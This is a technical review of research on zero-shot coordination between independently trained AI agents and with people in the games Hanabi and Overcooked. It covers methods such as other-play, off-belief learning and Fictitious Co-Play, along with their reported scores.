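The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player spends one of eight shared tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. The team gets a token back when it discards a card or completes a pile. It loses one of three lives when someone plays a card that does not fit. The score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25, or zero if the team runs out of lives.

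If Ann points to one of Ben's cards and says it is green, the rules guarantee that it is green. Researchers call this *grounded* information. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also tells Ben to play it. This second meaning comes only from their convention, and another pair might use the same hint to mean "don't discard this". Players need conventions because hints are scarce. Telling a player both the colour and the rank of a card takes two hints, and the team starts with eight hint tokens and 25 cards to play.

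Strangers can therefore agree on every fact in a hint and still misunderstand what the player giving it meant. In a small version of the game described in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the language model GPT 5.2 thought a hint from Gemini 3 Pro meant that both of the cards the hint pointed out were playable, but only one was.

Agents that learn by self-play invent their own conventions. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, found that learned policies were extremely brittle with unfamiliar teammates. A later program, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), averages 23.97 points with the partner it trained with and 2.52 with partners from other training runs. Hu and colleagues describe one such mismatched pairing, in which an agent named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this as an instruction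 to play its second card.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, other-play, with a game about levers. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. When every lever has a reward of 1, they can only pull at random, so they match one time in ten.

Suppose one lever now gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine still give 1. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores perfectly in training. But nothing distinguishes the nine from each other, so separate training runs tend to settle on different ones. Two independently trained agents match with probability $1/9$, for an average reward of about 0.11. They could have received 0.9 by both choosing the odd lever, which each can identify by its different reward. That lever would be the better choice even if its reward were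 only 0.2.

To turn this reasoning into a training rule, Hu and colleagues use the *symmetries* of a game. A symmetry $\phi$ is a way of renaming the states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged, so that for example

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s), \phi(a)) = R(s, a),$$

and likewise for the observations. Renaming also turns a policy $\pi$ into a policy $\phi(\pi)$, which does under the new names what $\pi$ did under the old ones. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. Other-play instead maximises

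$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, each equally likely. In other words, it looks for a policy that does well with a partner who has the same policy but may have swapped the names. In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways to shuffle the nine equal levers. If the policy is "pull the third lever", the renamed partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, and the policy scores $1/9$. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so pulling it scores 0.9.

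Hu and colleagues claim that other-play is the best rule that all designers could adopt. Their argument starts from the fact that renaming things for both players in the same way changes nothing. From this they show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\phi, \phi'}\left[J(\phi(\pi_1), \phi'(\pi_2))\right].$$

The right-hand side is the score when each designer draws a renaming at random. Designers without shared names are in that position, because no training rule can favour one version of a policy over its renamed versions. The other-play score is therefore the score their agents will get when they meet, and other-play maximises it. "Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination adds that if one designer uses other-play, the other cannot gain by using anything else.

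Other-play requires only a small change to self-play. At the start of each training game, each agent gets its own random shuffle of the names, which applies to both what it sees and how it acts. In Hanabi, the shuffle applies to the five colours, which play identical roles and can be ordered in $5! = 120$ ways. If an agent tries to use "blue" as a code for "play your fifth card", its partner may see "yellow" in this game and "red" in the next, so the agents never learn the code. The ranks are not shuffled because players have to play them in order, so they are not interchangeable.

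Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
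| SAD with the extra exercise | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved scores between agents that had not trained together, and self-play scores stayed almost the same. The extra exercise without other-play improved scores between these agents even more, probably because it encourages agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, without knowing how either worked. With the other-play agent they averaged 15.75 points and ran out of lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent they averaged 9.15 and ran out of lives in 85%. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. These averages include points from games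 in which the players ran out of lives, which the official rules score as zero, so official averages would be much lower. In the usual test, which pairs agents that differ only in their random seed, the self-play agent averaged 20.99, so a high score on that test does not guarantee that an agent can play well with people.

### Several solutions to the same problem

Hu and colleagues assume that other-play has only one solution, apart from renamings, but Treutlein and colleagues show that this can be false. They define the *label-free coordination problem*, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly chosen names, trains a team on it and keeps one member. The members from different designers then play together. The task is to find the single training rule that gives the highest expected score.

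Their counterexample has two levers and two rounds. In each round the players earn 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. They have to pull at random in the first round. If they pull different levers, they pull at random again. If they match, both can repeat the lever they just pulled, or both can switch to the other one. Either plan earns $1/2$ on average, and both are optimal under other-play. Renaming the levers doesn't turn one plan into the other, since "the same lever as before" means the same thing under any names. But if a repeater plays with a switcher, they pull different levers after every match and lose $1/2$ on average.

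Something similar seems to happen in Hanabi. Shuffling the colours prevents codes that depend on a particular colour, but not codes that treat all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' other-play agents used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". None of the 120 possible shuffles changes that rule, and none would change a rule that meant "play your fourth card" instead. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that incompatible solutions of this kind, rather than poor training, may explain why other-play agents trained without the extra exercise scored over eight points less with independently trained partners than in self-play.

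They fix this by breaking ties. Each designer trains several teams with other-play, ranks them using a function that all designers share and that doesn't depend on names, and keeps the top one. In their experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights assigned a number to every possible course of play, and the designer kept the team with the highest average. They prove that other-play with such a tie-break solves the label-free problem, and in two small games the method came close to the best possible score.

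Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider the repair unsatisfactory, because a shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without. A more natural tie-break, such as a preference for simple plans, would favour repeating over switching, but it wouldn't always help. In another of their games, one player has an extra task, which makes the players distinguishable. Other-play then produces a plan in which one particular player changes levers after a miss. This choice looks arbitrary, and it would be more sensible for both to pull at random again, but a tie-break can't select a plan that other-play never produces. They propose letting designers agree on general ideas but not on seeds, parameters or code, and admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague.

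In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the details of implementing other-play matter. They built 22 versions that differed in network type and technical settings, trained eight teams with each, and discarded 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a negligible difference. The result is reassuring but narrow, because one group wrote all the versions, based them on one learning algorithm, and tested them only in the game Yokai.

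### Reading a hint as if it were random

Another approach is to limit how much an agent reads into its partner's moves. In *K-level reasoning*, level 0 acts at random and each higher level learns a best response to the one below. Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi in their work on other-play. After ten levels, the agents scored poorly, averaging 6.54 in self-play and 2.05 with agents from other runs. The problem starts at level 1, where an agent expects its partner to keep moving at random. Such a partner won't use hints, so the agent has no reason to give them.

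In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) train an agent to assume that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ chose all moves so far and that the new policy $\pi_1$ will choose all moves from now on. At the first level, $\pi_0$ is random, so the agent reads a hint as though a random player had given it, but expects its partner to make good use of the agent's own hints.

Return to Ann's green hint, and suppose that Ben has seen no other green card and the green pile is empty. Only a green 1 is playable. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the card is playable with probability 0.3. To read more into the hint, Ben needs to know how Ann chooses her hints:

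- If Ann hints at random, she is equally likely to name the card green whether or not it is playable. The hint tells Ben only the colour, and the probability stays at 0.3.
- If Ann names a colour only when the card is playable, the probability is 1.
- If Ann would name the card green 60% of the time when it is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives $0.18/(0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72$.

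An agent at the first level always uses the first reading. It will not misunderstand a stranger's code, because it doesn't look for one. But it also fails to understand when Ann means "play this", so she has to use a second token to tell Ben that the card is a 1.

The policy $\pi_1$ follows the noisily rational formula, with $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau_i, a)$ as the value of an action $a$. This is the score that player $i$ can expect if it takes $a$ after history $\tau_i$, given that $\pi_0$ chose the moves up to then and $\pi_1$ chooses the later ones. In a game where players take turns, only one policy fits this description for a given $\pi_0$ and $\beta$. At the last move, there is no future to consider and $\pi_0$ fixes what the player believes, so the formula gives one answer. The second-last move then has one answer too, and so on back to the start. Designers who train independently with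 the same $\pi_0$ and $\beta$ should therefore arrive at the same policy without knowing the game's symmetries.

Hanabi has far too many histories to solve this way, so Hu and colleagues approximate the solution. They train one network to predict which cards a player might hold if $\pi_0$ had made all the earlier moves. At each turn of a training game, this network samples a possible hand, and the agent learns from what its action would lead to if that hand were real.

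Hu and colleagues then repeated the procedure. At level 2 the agent assumes that a level 1 player made the past moves, at level 3 a level 2 player, and so on. Since a level 1 player tends to give useful facts, a level 2 agent can start to infer that a card is probably playable when somebody mentions it. They tested all four levels with a clone, a network trained to imitate human moves from an online board game site.

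| Agent | Self-play | Other training runs | Clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning (a newer version) | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 scores nearly 21 points without any conventions, which is surprisingly high. In self-play, it scores roughly three points less than level 4 because it ignores what a partner's choices reveal. It knows both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it plays.

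Each further level also assumes more about how the partner thinks, and higher levels evidently suit some partners better than others. With an agent that communicates mainly by rank, the score rose from 10.83 at level 1 to 15.99 at level 2, then fell to 14.46 at level 4. With an agent that prefers colours, it kept rising, to 21.78.

Human players seem to rank fairly low on this ladder. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) calculate how often a play should fail given only the hints and the visible cards, and treat a lower failure rate as a sign of conventions. On the conventions that both people and off-belief agents use, people did no better than level 2. People also used conventions both earlier and later in the game than the agents did.

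Off-belief learning is less useful when players act at the same time. In the two-robot corridor, the robots can solve the problem by both keeping left or both keeping right, so the method no longer gives a unique policy. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as if one player went first and hid its choice. But the second robot would assume that the first had moved at random, so it would have no reason to prefer either side.

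### Learning the symmetries, or avoiding the need for them

Other-play does not have this difficulty with simultaneous moves, but somebody has to supply the symmetries, and the colours of Hanabi turn out to be too few. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, use a broader kind that an agent can learn for itself. A renaming counts as an expected return symmetry if it turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, even if it changes the rules of the game. (The definition covers only policies that try every action with some probability, so that it also constrains play in unusual situations.)

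For example, suppose two agents can agree on either of two routes. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other gives the same reward a step later. Swapping the routes changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is not a symmetry of the game. But it turns one optimal convention into another, and a partner from a different training run may well have learned the other convention.

An agent looks for such symmetries in Hanabi by first training six teams through self-play. It then picks two actions to swap, and a network learns how to rename the observations so that the teams still score well after the swap. The agent tries 64 swaps, keeps the 11 renamings that best preserve the score, and trains with other-play on those. Agents that did this independently averaged 21.64 with each other, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour shuffles and 4.02 for self-play. The 8.61 average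 is much lower than Hu and colleagues' results for other-play because the underlying learning algorithm is different, so scores are only comparable within one study.

The method doesn't solve the game with two levers and two rounds, since no renaming of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". It also lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28 in a version of the cooking game Overcooked, although it raised the average score between strangers from 6.74 to 15.8.

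Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, propose something simpler. Many learning algorithms pay agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, to keep them exploring. Forkel and colleagues make the bonus much larger than usual, and after training have the agent always take its most probable action. They illustrate the idea with this game:

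| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on "both play 1" or "both play 2", and agents from different training runs average 0 when paired. A large bonus keeps both players close to random. Against a random partner, actions 1 and 2 are each worth $(2 - 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3$ and action 3 is worth 1, so every training run comes to prefer action 3. Forkel and colleagues prove that in any Dec-POMDP, a large enough bonus leads training to the same policy from every starting point, at least in an idealised version of the algorithm that keeps a separate entry for every history. They also report that in Hanabi, a standard algorithm with a large bonus scored better than all earlier specialised methods when agents from different training runs played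 together.

But the policy that all runs agree on can be bad, as in the ten-lever game. With a nearly random partner, each lever with a reward of 1 has an expected reward of about 0.1, and the odd lever about 0.09, so the agents learn to avoid the one lever they could have agreed on. Forkel and colleagues prove a failure of this type in a small game of their own and find very poor play in Yokai when the bonus is large enough to make all runs agree. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tested the method in three other games. In two of them, no size of bonus fully closed the gap between self-play and play with strangers. In the third, a newer version of Overcooked, the gap closed only after self-play had become much worse.

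Self-play may produce compatible agents without the bonus. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes an agent that learns by self-play and plays about as well with agents from other training runs as with itself.

### How well agents now play with people

In two-player Hanabi, the best agents now score almost as well with unfamiliar human-like partners as those partners score with copies of themselves. The evidence comes mainly from simulated human players, because games with real people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025) built their simulated players from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live.

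Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones to predict the human players' moves. The clones were fragile, and the two-player ones lost all their lives in 11% to 18% of games with copies of themselves, presumably because one odd move leads to positions that people rarely reach. The researchers therefore trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for playing differently from the original clone. The resulting *human proxies* almost never lost all their lives. The two-player proxies correctly predicted 63% of human moves in games they had not seen, slightly fewer than the clones did, and gave hints about as often as people do.

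Anyone can register an agent for 1,000 games with the proxies, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants can use a small public set of human games, 1,858 of them for two players. These were the first two-player results:

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 20 |
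| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone | Public set | 2.12 | 0 |
| *For comparison:* best response to a clone | Full set | 22.59 | 23 |
| *For comparison:* the proxies with themselves | Full set | 22.76 | 23 |

Off-belief learning scored within two points of the proxies without training on any human games, and did better than every method that learned from the public set. With the full set, however, training a best response to a clone removed nearly all of the difference. Designers who have plenty of data on how people play may therefore not need zero-shot methods. Other-play had a median score of 19 but a mean of 13.91, so it often played well but failed completely in many games. An agent trained with a large population of partners had a similar mean of 14.01.

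Play is much weaker with three players. The best entry, the general-purpose language model DeepSeek-R1, scored 14.62 over only 100 games, compared with 20.86 for the proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained off-belief agent for three players.

The proxies also represent a particular kind of player. All the games come from one online community that shares a large set of written conventions, and people in the public two-player games averaged 23.4 points. A casual newcomer would play very differently. Dizdarević and colleagues call playing with people the ultimate test, but they have not yet tried this with the proxies.

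*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents that had learned from human games with human experts who had more than 500 hours of experience. The agents and the experts each played with a varied group of strangers under random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not identify them. Both agents scored higher than the experts overall, but the comparison somewhat favors the agents, because many advanced players rarely play the standard two-player game and mostly play with people they know. The agents tended to do better than the experts with less experienced partners, while the experts did clearly better than the agents with expert partners, although each group played only a few games.

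## Overcooked: training with many different partners

In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and can block each other. They act at the same time, whereas Hanabi players take turns and can think about a hint before acting on it. In the standard version, both cooks see the whole kitchen and want to deliver as much soup as possible, but neither knows what the other will do next. Most researchers who work on the game train an agent with many different partners, hoping that any new person it plays with will resemble some of them.

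### Why self-play agents cook badly with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that later studies build on. A cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. A test game lasts 400 steps.

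Each of the five layouts poses a different problem. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they must agree on which way to walk round a loop. Forced Coordination separates them, so one has to pass ingredients to the other. In Counter Circuit, handing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver the soup.

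Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why self-play works when agents compete against people but not when they cooperate with them. In the competitive game, an agent that assumes its opponent will play perfectly expects 3 points, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, an agent that assumes its partner will play perfectly expects 8 points, but gets 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

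To test this in Overcooked, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per layout. They split the records in half and trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. One imitator served as a training partner, and the other was a human proxy that stood in for a new person during tests. They then compared an agent trained by self-play, an agent from population-based training, and an agent trained with the first imitator. In population-based training, a group of agents practise with each other, and copies of the best replace the worst. The self-play and population agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the proxy. The agent trained with the imitator scored much higher with the proxy than either of them did.

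Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one of the three agents. The agent that had trained with the imitator scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) and the population agent ($p < 0.01$). It scored higher than both in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than when the agents were paired with the proxy, perhaps because people learn to work around an agent's habits and the proxy cannot. In Coordination Ring, for example, the self-play and population agents usually moved in only one direction and collided repeatedly with the person until the person gave way.

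Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that computes near-optimal actions for a given model of its partner. It did well when it both planned and played with the proxy. When it planned with the imitator but played with the proxy, it got stuck in loops, although both networks had learned from people playing the same layouts. The researchers had made both networks deterministic to keep planning feasible, so the planner treated its prediction of the partner's next action as certain. A learned agent tolerated the same error much better, probably because it had practised in many situations and did not depend on one exact prediction.

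### Fictitious Co-Play

Recording people is expensive, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, avoid it with a method called Fictitious Co-Play (FCP):

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point.
2. Save each agent three times: before it has learned anything, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training.
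3. Freeze all 96 saved agents, so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96, so that it learns a best response to the whole collection.

In symbols, the new agent's policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\frac{1}{96} \sum_{n=1}^{32} \sum_{c=1}^{3} J(\pi, \pi_n^{(c)}),$$

where $\pi_n^{(c)}$ is the version of agent $n$ saved at stage $c$. The separate runs provide different conventions, such as clockwise and anticlockwise, and the three stages provide different levels of skill. Saving the early versions costs no extra training. The partners never adapt, so the new agent has to. It also has a memory, which lets it change its behaviour during a game according to what its partner has done.

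To find out what each ingredient adds, Strouse and colleagues removed the early versions, added variety in the partners' network designs, or did both. They tested the resulting agents with an imitator of people, with self-play agents from other runs, and with untrained agents. The scores are average deliveries per game across five layouts:

| Test partner | Full method | No early versions | Varied networks added | Varied networks, no early versions |
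|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Other self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The partners' early versions matter most. An agent that practised only with 32 finished experts made fewer than half as many deliveries with the imitator as one that also practised with beginners. Varying the partners' networks helps only when the early versions are missing. The full method's gain with untrained partners is unsurprising, since it trains with such agents, but its gain with the imitator is more impressive because neither agent had trained on human data.

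In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soup on average than teams with any of the other agents, which had learned by self-play, in a population, or with an imitator of people ($p < 0.001$ in each comparison). Participants also preferred the FCP agent to all the others. It moved more than they did, a sign that it got stuck behind people less often. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents used one much more than the other.

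This does not settle whether human data is useful. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout and used half the data to train the imitator that their rival agent practised with. Carroll and colleagues had about three times as many games. In Hanabi, a best response to a clone of human play improved considerably when the clone learned from far more games, and the same might happen in Overcooked.

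### What counts as a different partner

Thirty-two training runs may produce many nearly identical cooks and still leave out a habit that people have. Strouse and colleagues warn that complex games may need an unrealistically large collection of partners. Other researchers therefore deliberately train partners to differ from one another, which requires a definition of difference.

The simplest definition compares actions. Maximum-entropy population-based training (MEP), which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, rewards agents for doing what the rest of the population rarely does. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, use a bonus of this kind, which in simplified form is

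$$r_{\text{div}} = -\log \bar{\pi}(a \mid s),$$

where $\bar{\pi}(a \mid s)$ is the average probability that members of the population take action $a$ in state $s$. If nine out of ten cooks go clockwise round a ring, going clockwise earns a bonus of about 0.1 and going anticlockwise about 2.3. But some differences in action are irrelevant to a partner. Two cooks who pace about differently while the soup boils earn a bonus for it, although a teammate may be able to treat them exactly alike.

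A definition based on best responses ignores such differences. Two partners count as different if a teammate has to behave differently to do well with each. In 2023 Arrasy Rahman and colleagues proposed BRDiv, which trains partners to differ in this sense, and their later method LBRDiv aims for a *minimum coverage set*, the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. In the corridor that set has two members, stepping left and stepping right. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measure how similar two trained pairs $A$ and $B$ are by swapping their members. If $J_{AA}$ and $J_{BB}$ are the scores of the original pairs, and $J_{AB}$ and $J_{BA}$ those of the two mixed pairs, the similarity is

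$$\frac{J_{AB} + J_{BA}}{J_{AA} + J_{BB}}.$$

If each pair earns 200 points on its own and the two mixed pairs earn 40 and 60, the similarity is $100/400 = 0.25$.

This definition can go wrong during training, because a cook can make itself incompatible with others by learning to recognise strangers and refusing to work with them. Such a partner counts as very different under the formula, but a learner gains nothing useful from training with it. CoMeDi, a method that Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues published in 2023, discourages this by letting a stranger play for a while, then putting the cook back with a compatible teammate and rewarding it for doing well from there. If the cook wrecked the kitchen while the stranger was playing, that reward is harder to earn.

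Another approach is to learn a continuous space of partner styles and draw new partners from it. GAMMA, the method of *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), works this way. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, set out the mathematics that it shares with later methods. One network, the encoder $q$, reads a recorded game $\tau$ and compresses the partner's behaviour into a short list of numbers $z$. Another, the decoder $p$, uses $z$ and the history so far, $h_t$, to predict the partner's next action $a_t$. Training maximises

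$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

averaged over the recorded games. The sum rewards accurate predictions. The last term keeps the lists close to a simple distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard bell curve, with a strength set by $\beta$ (a different coefficient from the one in the noisily rational model). A designer can then draw a random $z$, and the decoder will play as a partner in that style. The records can come from people or from simulated agents. A style halfway between two real ones may not make sense, however. Between a cook who goes clockwise and one who goes anticlockwise there may only be one who dithers.

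No definition of variety has clearly proved best. Yang and colleagues tested several methods in kitchens where a cook sees only its surroundings. With unfamiliar partners in an open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163.3, FCP 141.6 and MEP 115.9, but in the other three kitchens the methods were within five points. Their method, PIP, also learns a space of styles, and it estimates where the partner is when out of sight and what the partner will do next. PIP scored 249.0 in the open kitchen, and 125.8 in a ring where the other three scored about 50. Keeping track of the partner may therefore matter more than how one defines variety, although PIP also learns the styles differently.

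*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) forces variety more directly by penalising a partner for entering certain randomly chosen states, so that it has to find another way to do the task. A cook that loses points for using the top pot, for instance, will learn to use the bottom one. If the blocked state is essential, such as picking up the only plate, the partner becomes useless, so the method gradually blocks such states less often.

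They tested it in a game outside Overcooked where four agents have to reach four different destinations. There are 24 equally good ways to divide the destinations, each a possible convention. The average scores were:

| Method | With copies of itself | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 987.0 | 236.3 |
| MEP | 960.0 | 127.6 |
| GAMMA | 942.5 | 146.1 |
| State blocking | 982.0 | 957.2 |

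Even if each self-play run picked one of the 24 divisions at random, 32 runs would cover only about 18 on average. Limited coverage is probably only part of the problem, because FCP also teaches agents to follow partners who never adapt, which leaves a group of FCP agents with no one to follow. Kang and colleagues tuned their own method separately for each environment but used the official versions of the others, which may have widened the gap. Each agent in this test also had partners trained by the same method, so, as in Hanabi, the high score may not carry over to play with people.

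### Looking for the partners and kitchens that cause trouble

All these methods choose the partners without regard to what the learner finds difficult. ROTATE, which Caroline Wang, Arrasy Rahman and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead alternates between training the learner and creating partners that expose its weaknesses. It looks for partners with whom the learner has high *regret*, the gap between what the best possible teammate would earn with that partner and what the learner earns:

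$$\text{regret}(\pi, \pi_p) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi_p) - J(\pi, \pi_p).$$

ROTATE looks for partners with whom the learner has high regret, which is the gap between the best teammate's score with that partner and the learner's. Searching for the partner with whom the learner scores lowest would produce saboteurs. If a saboteur allows even the best teammate only 10 points and the learner gets 5, the regret is 5. With a competent cook who has an unfamiliar routine, the best teammate might score 200 and the learner 40. The regret is then 160, and this cook is a much better partner to practise with. Regret is also high with a cook that refuses to work with strangers, so ROTATE, like CoMeDi, also requires partners to cooperate from situations reached in play with the learner. ROTATE did better than earlier methods in tests with unfamiliar simulated teammates.

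Regret is hard to estimate because the designer has to know how well the best teammate would do. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compares regret with plain score for choosing training layouts. Agents trained on layouts chosen by score did better with a human proxy in all five test layouts. This result concerns the choice of layouts, so it doesn't contradict ROTATE, but it does show that plain score can work better than regret, even though regret is more attractive in theory.

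Training in many different kitchens may make it unnecessary to train with many partners. Carroll and colleagues trained a separate agent for each layout, and suggested that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general ways to coordinate. In 2025 Kunal Jha and colleagues tested this with a method called Cross-Environment Cooperation. Their agent practises with a single partner, but in kitchens generated by a program that can produce billions of layouts. This favours habits that help in nearly every kitchen, such as giving way in narrow passages, over agreements that depend on one layout, such as which cook uses the top pot. Jha and colleagues report that their agents worked better with people than competing agents did.

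Cross-Environment Cooperation needs much more training than the other methods. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, it trained for 3 billion steps, GAMMA for 100 million, and the rest for 30 million. It also needs a program that can generate the relevant variations, which is easy to write for a grid of counters and pots but harder for a hospital ward.

### Does Overcooked test coordination?

If training in many kitchens works as well as training with many partners, the difficulty may be unfamiliar situations rather than unfamiliar partners. A cook trained by self-play always sees the same few situations. If a person leaves a plate on a counter where the cook's training partner never left one, the cook may freeze because its network has never processed such a scene, even though the person follows no unusual convention and a sensible response is obvious.

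Tobias Gessler, Tin Dizdarević and colleagues tested this explanation in 2025. They kept self-play but mixed in states that an unfamiliar partner might have led to. Independently trained agents then coordinated in Overcooked without having practised with a varied population of partners. The researchers concluded that most failures in the game come from unfamiliar states, and that Overcooked is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

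This criticism changes how one should read the earlier results. Carroll and colleagues had considered that their imitator might help simply because it behaved erratically and so exposed the learner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should have had the same benefit and did not. But this was weak evidence, because the agents in such a population tend to become alike. The results for FCP also fit the criticism. It gained most from including beginners, who wander about and leave things in odd places. This helped far more than adding network designs. The agents are no less useful to people, who also leave things in odd places, but a high score in Overcooked is not good evidence that an agent can work out a partner's conventions.

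Agents can also easily do without such inferences in the standard game, because both cooks see everything. An agent that meets someone coming clockwise can simply react. Gessler and colleagues therefore built OvercookedV2, in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen and one may know something about the recipe that the other doesn't. The cooks then need a way to share that information, as in Hanabi. Starting positions are random, the recipe can change after each delivery, and the cooks lose points for a wrong dish. In their experiments, seeing many different states was no longer enough for agents to coordinate well.

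### Adapting during a game

An FCP agent can in principle use its memory to recognise its partner, but Ni and colleagues argue that a single agent often settles for a compromise that works tolerably with everyone. They demonstrate this with a game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. There are 24 possible codes, and Bob learns the true number after each of 16 rounds, so he could work out Alice's code. As the number of training Alices grew, an agent trained with all of them had more and more trouble doing this, while Ni and colleagues' method continued to adapt.

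Their method, TBS, resembles PLASTIC-Policy from robot soccer, but it recognises groups of partners rather than individual teams:

1. Train ten partners with randomly altered rewards, so that they develop different habits.
2. Measure how well they play with each other, and use the similarity formula above to group those that are compatible.
3. Train a specialist teammate for each group.
4. For each group, train a network to predict what a partner intends to do next, such as fetch an onion or deliver a dish. Train one more network on all the groups together.
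5. During play, find the group whose predictions are closest to those of the general network, and use that group's specialist.

The TBS agent picks a specialist at random before it has observed its partner. In seven kitchens with unfamiliar simulated partners, it scored higher on average than a single agent trained as a best response to all ten partners. TBS matched or beat that agent in six of the seven kitchens when both cooks could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. In Counter Circuit, increasing the collection from 5 to 75 partners improved both agents, but TBS improved more. A rival method, which updates a Bayesian belief about the partner, chose the same action as a cook trained with that partner more often than TBS did. Its average score was still lower, evidently because some actions matter much more than others.

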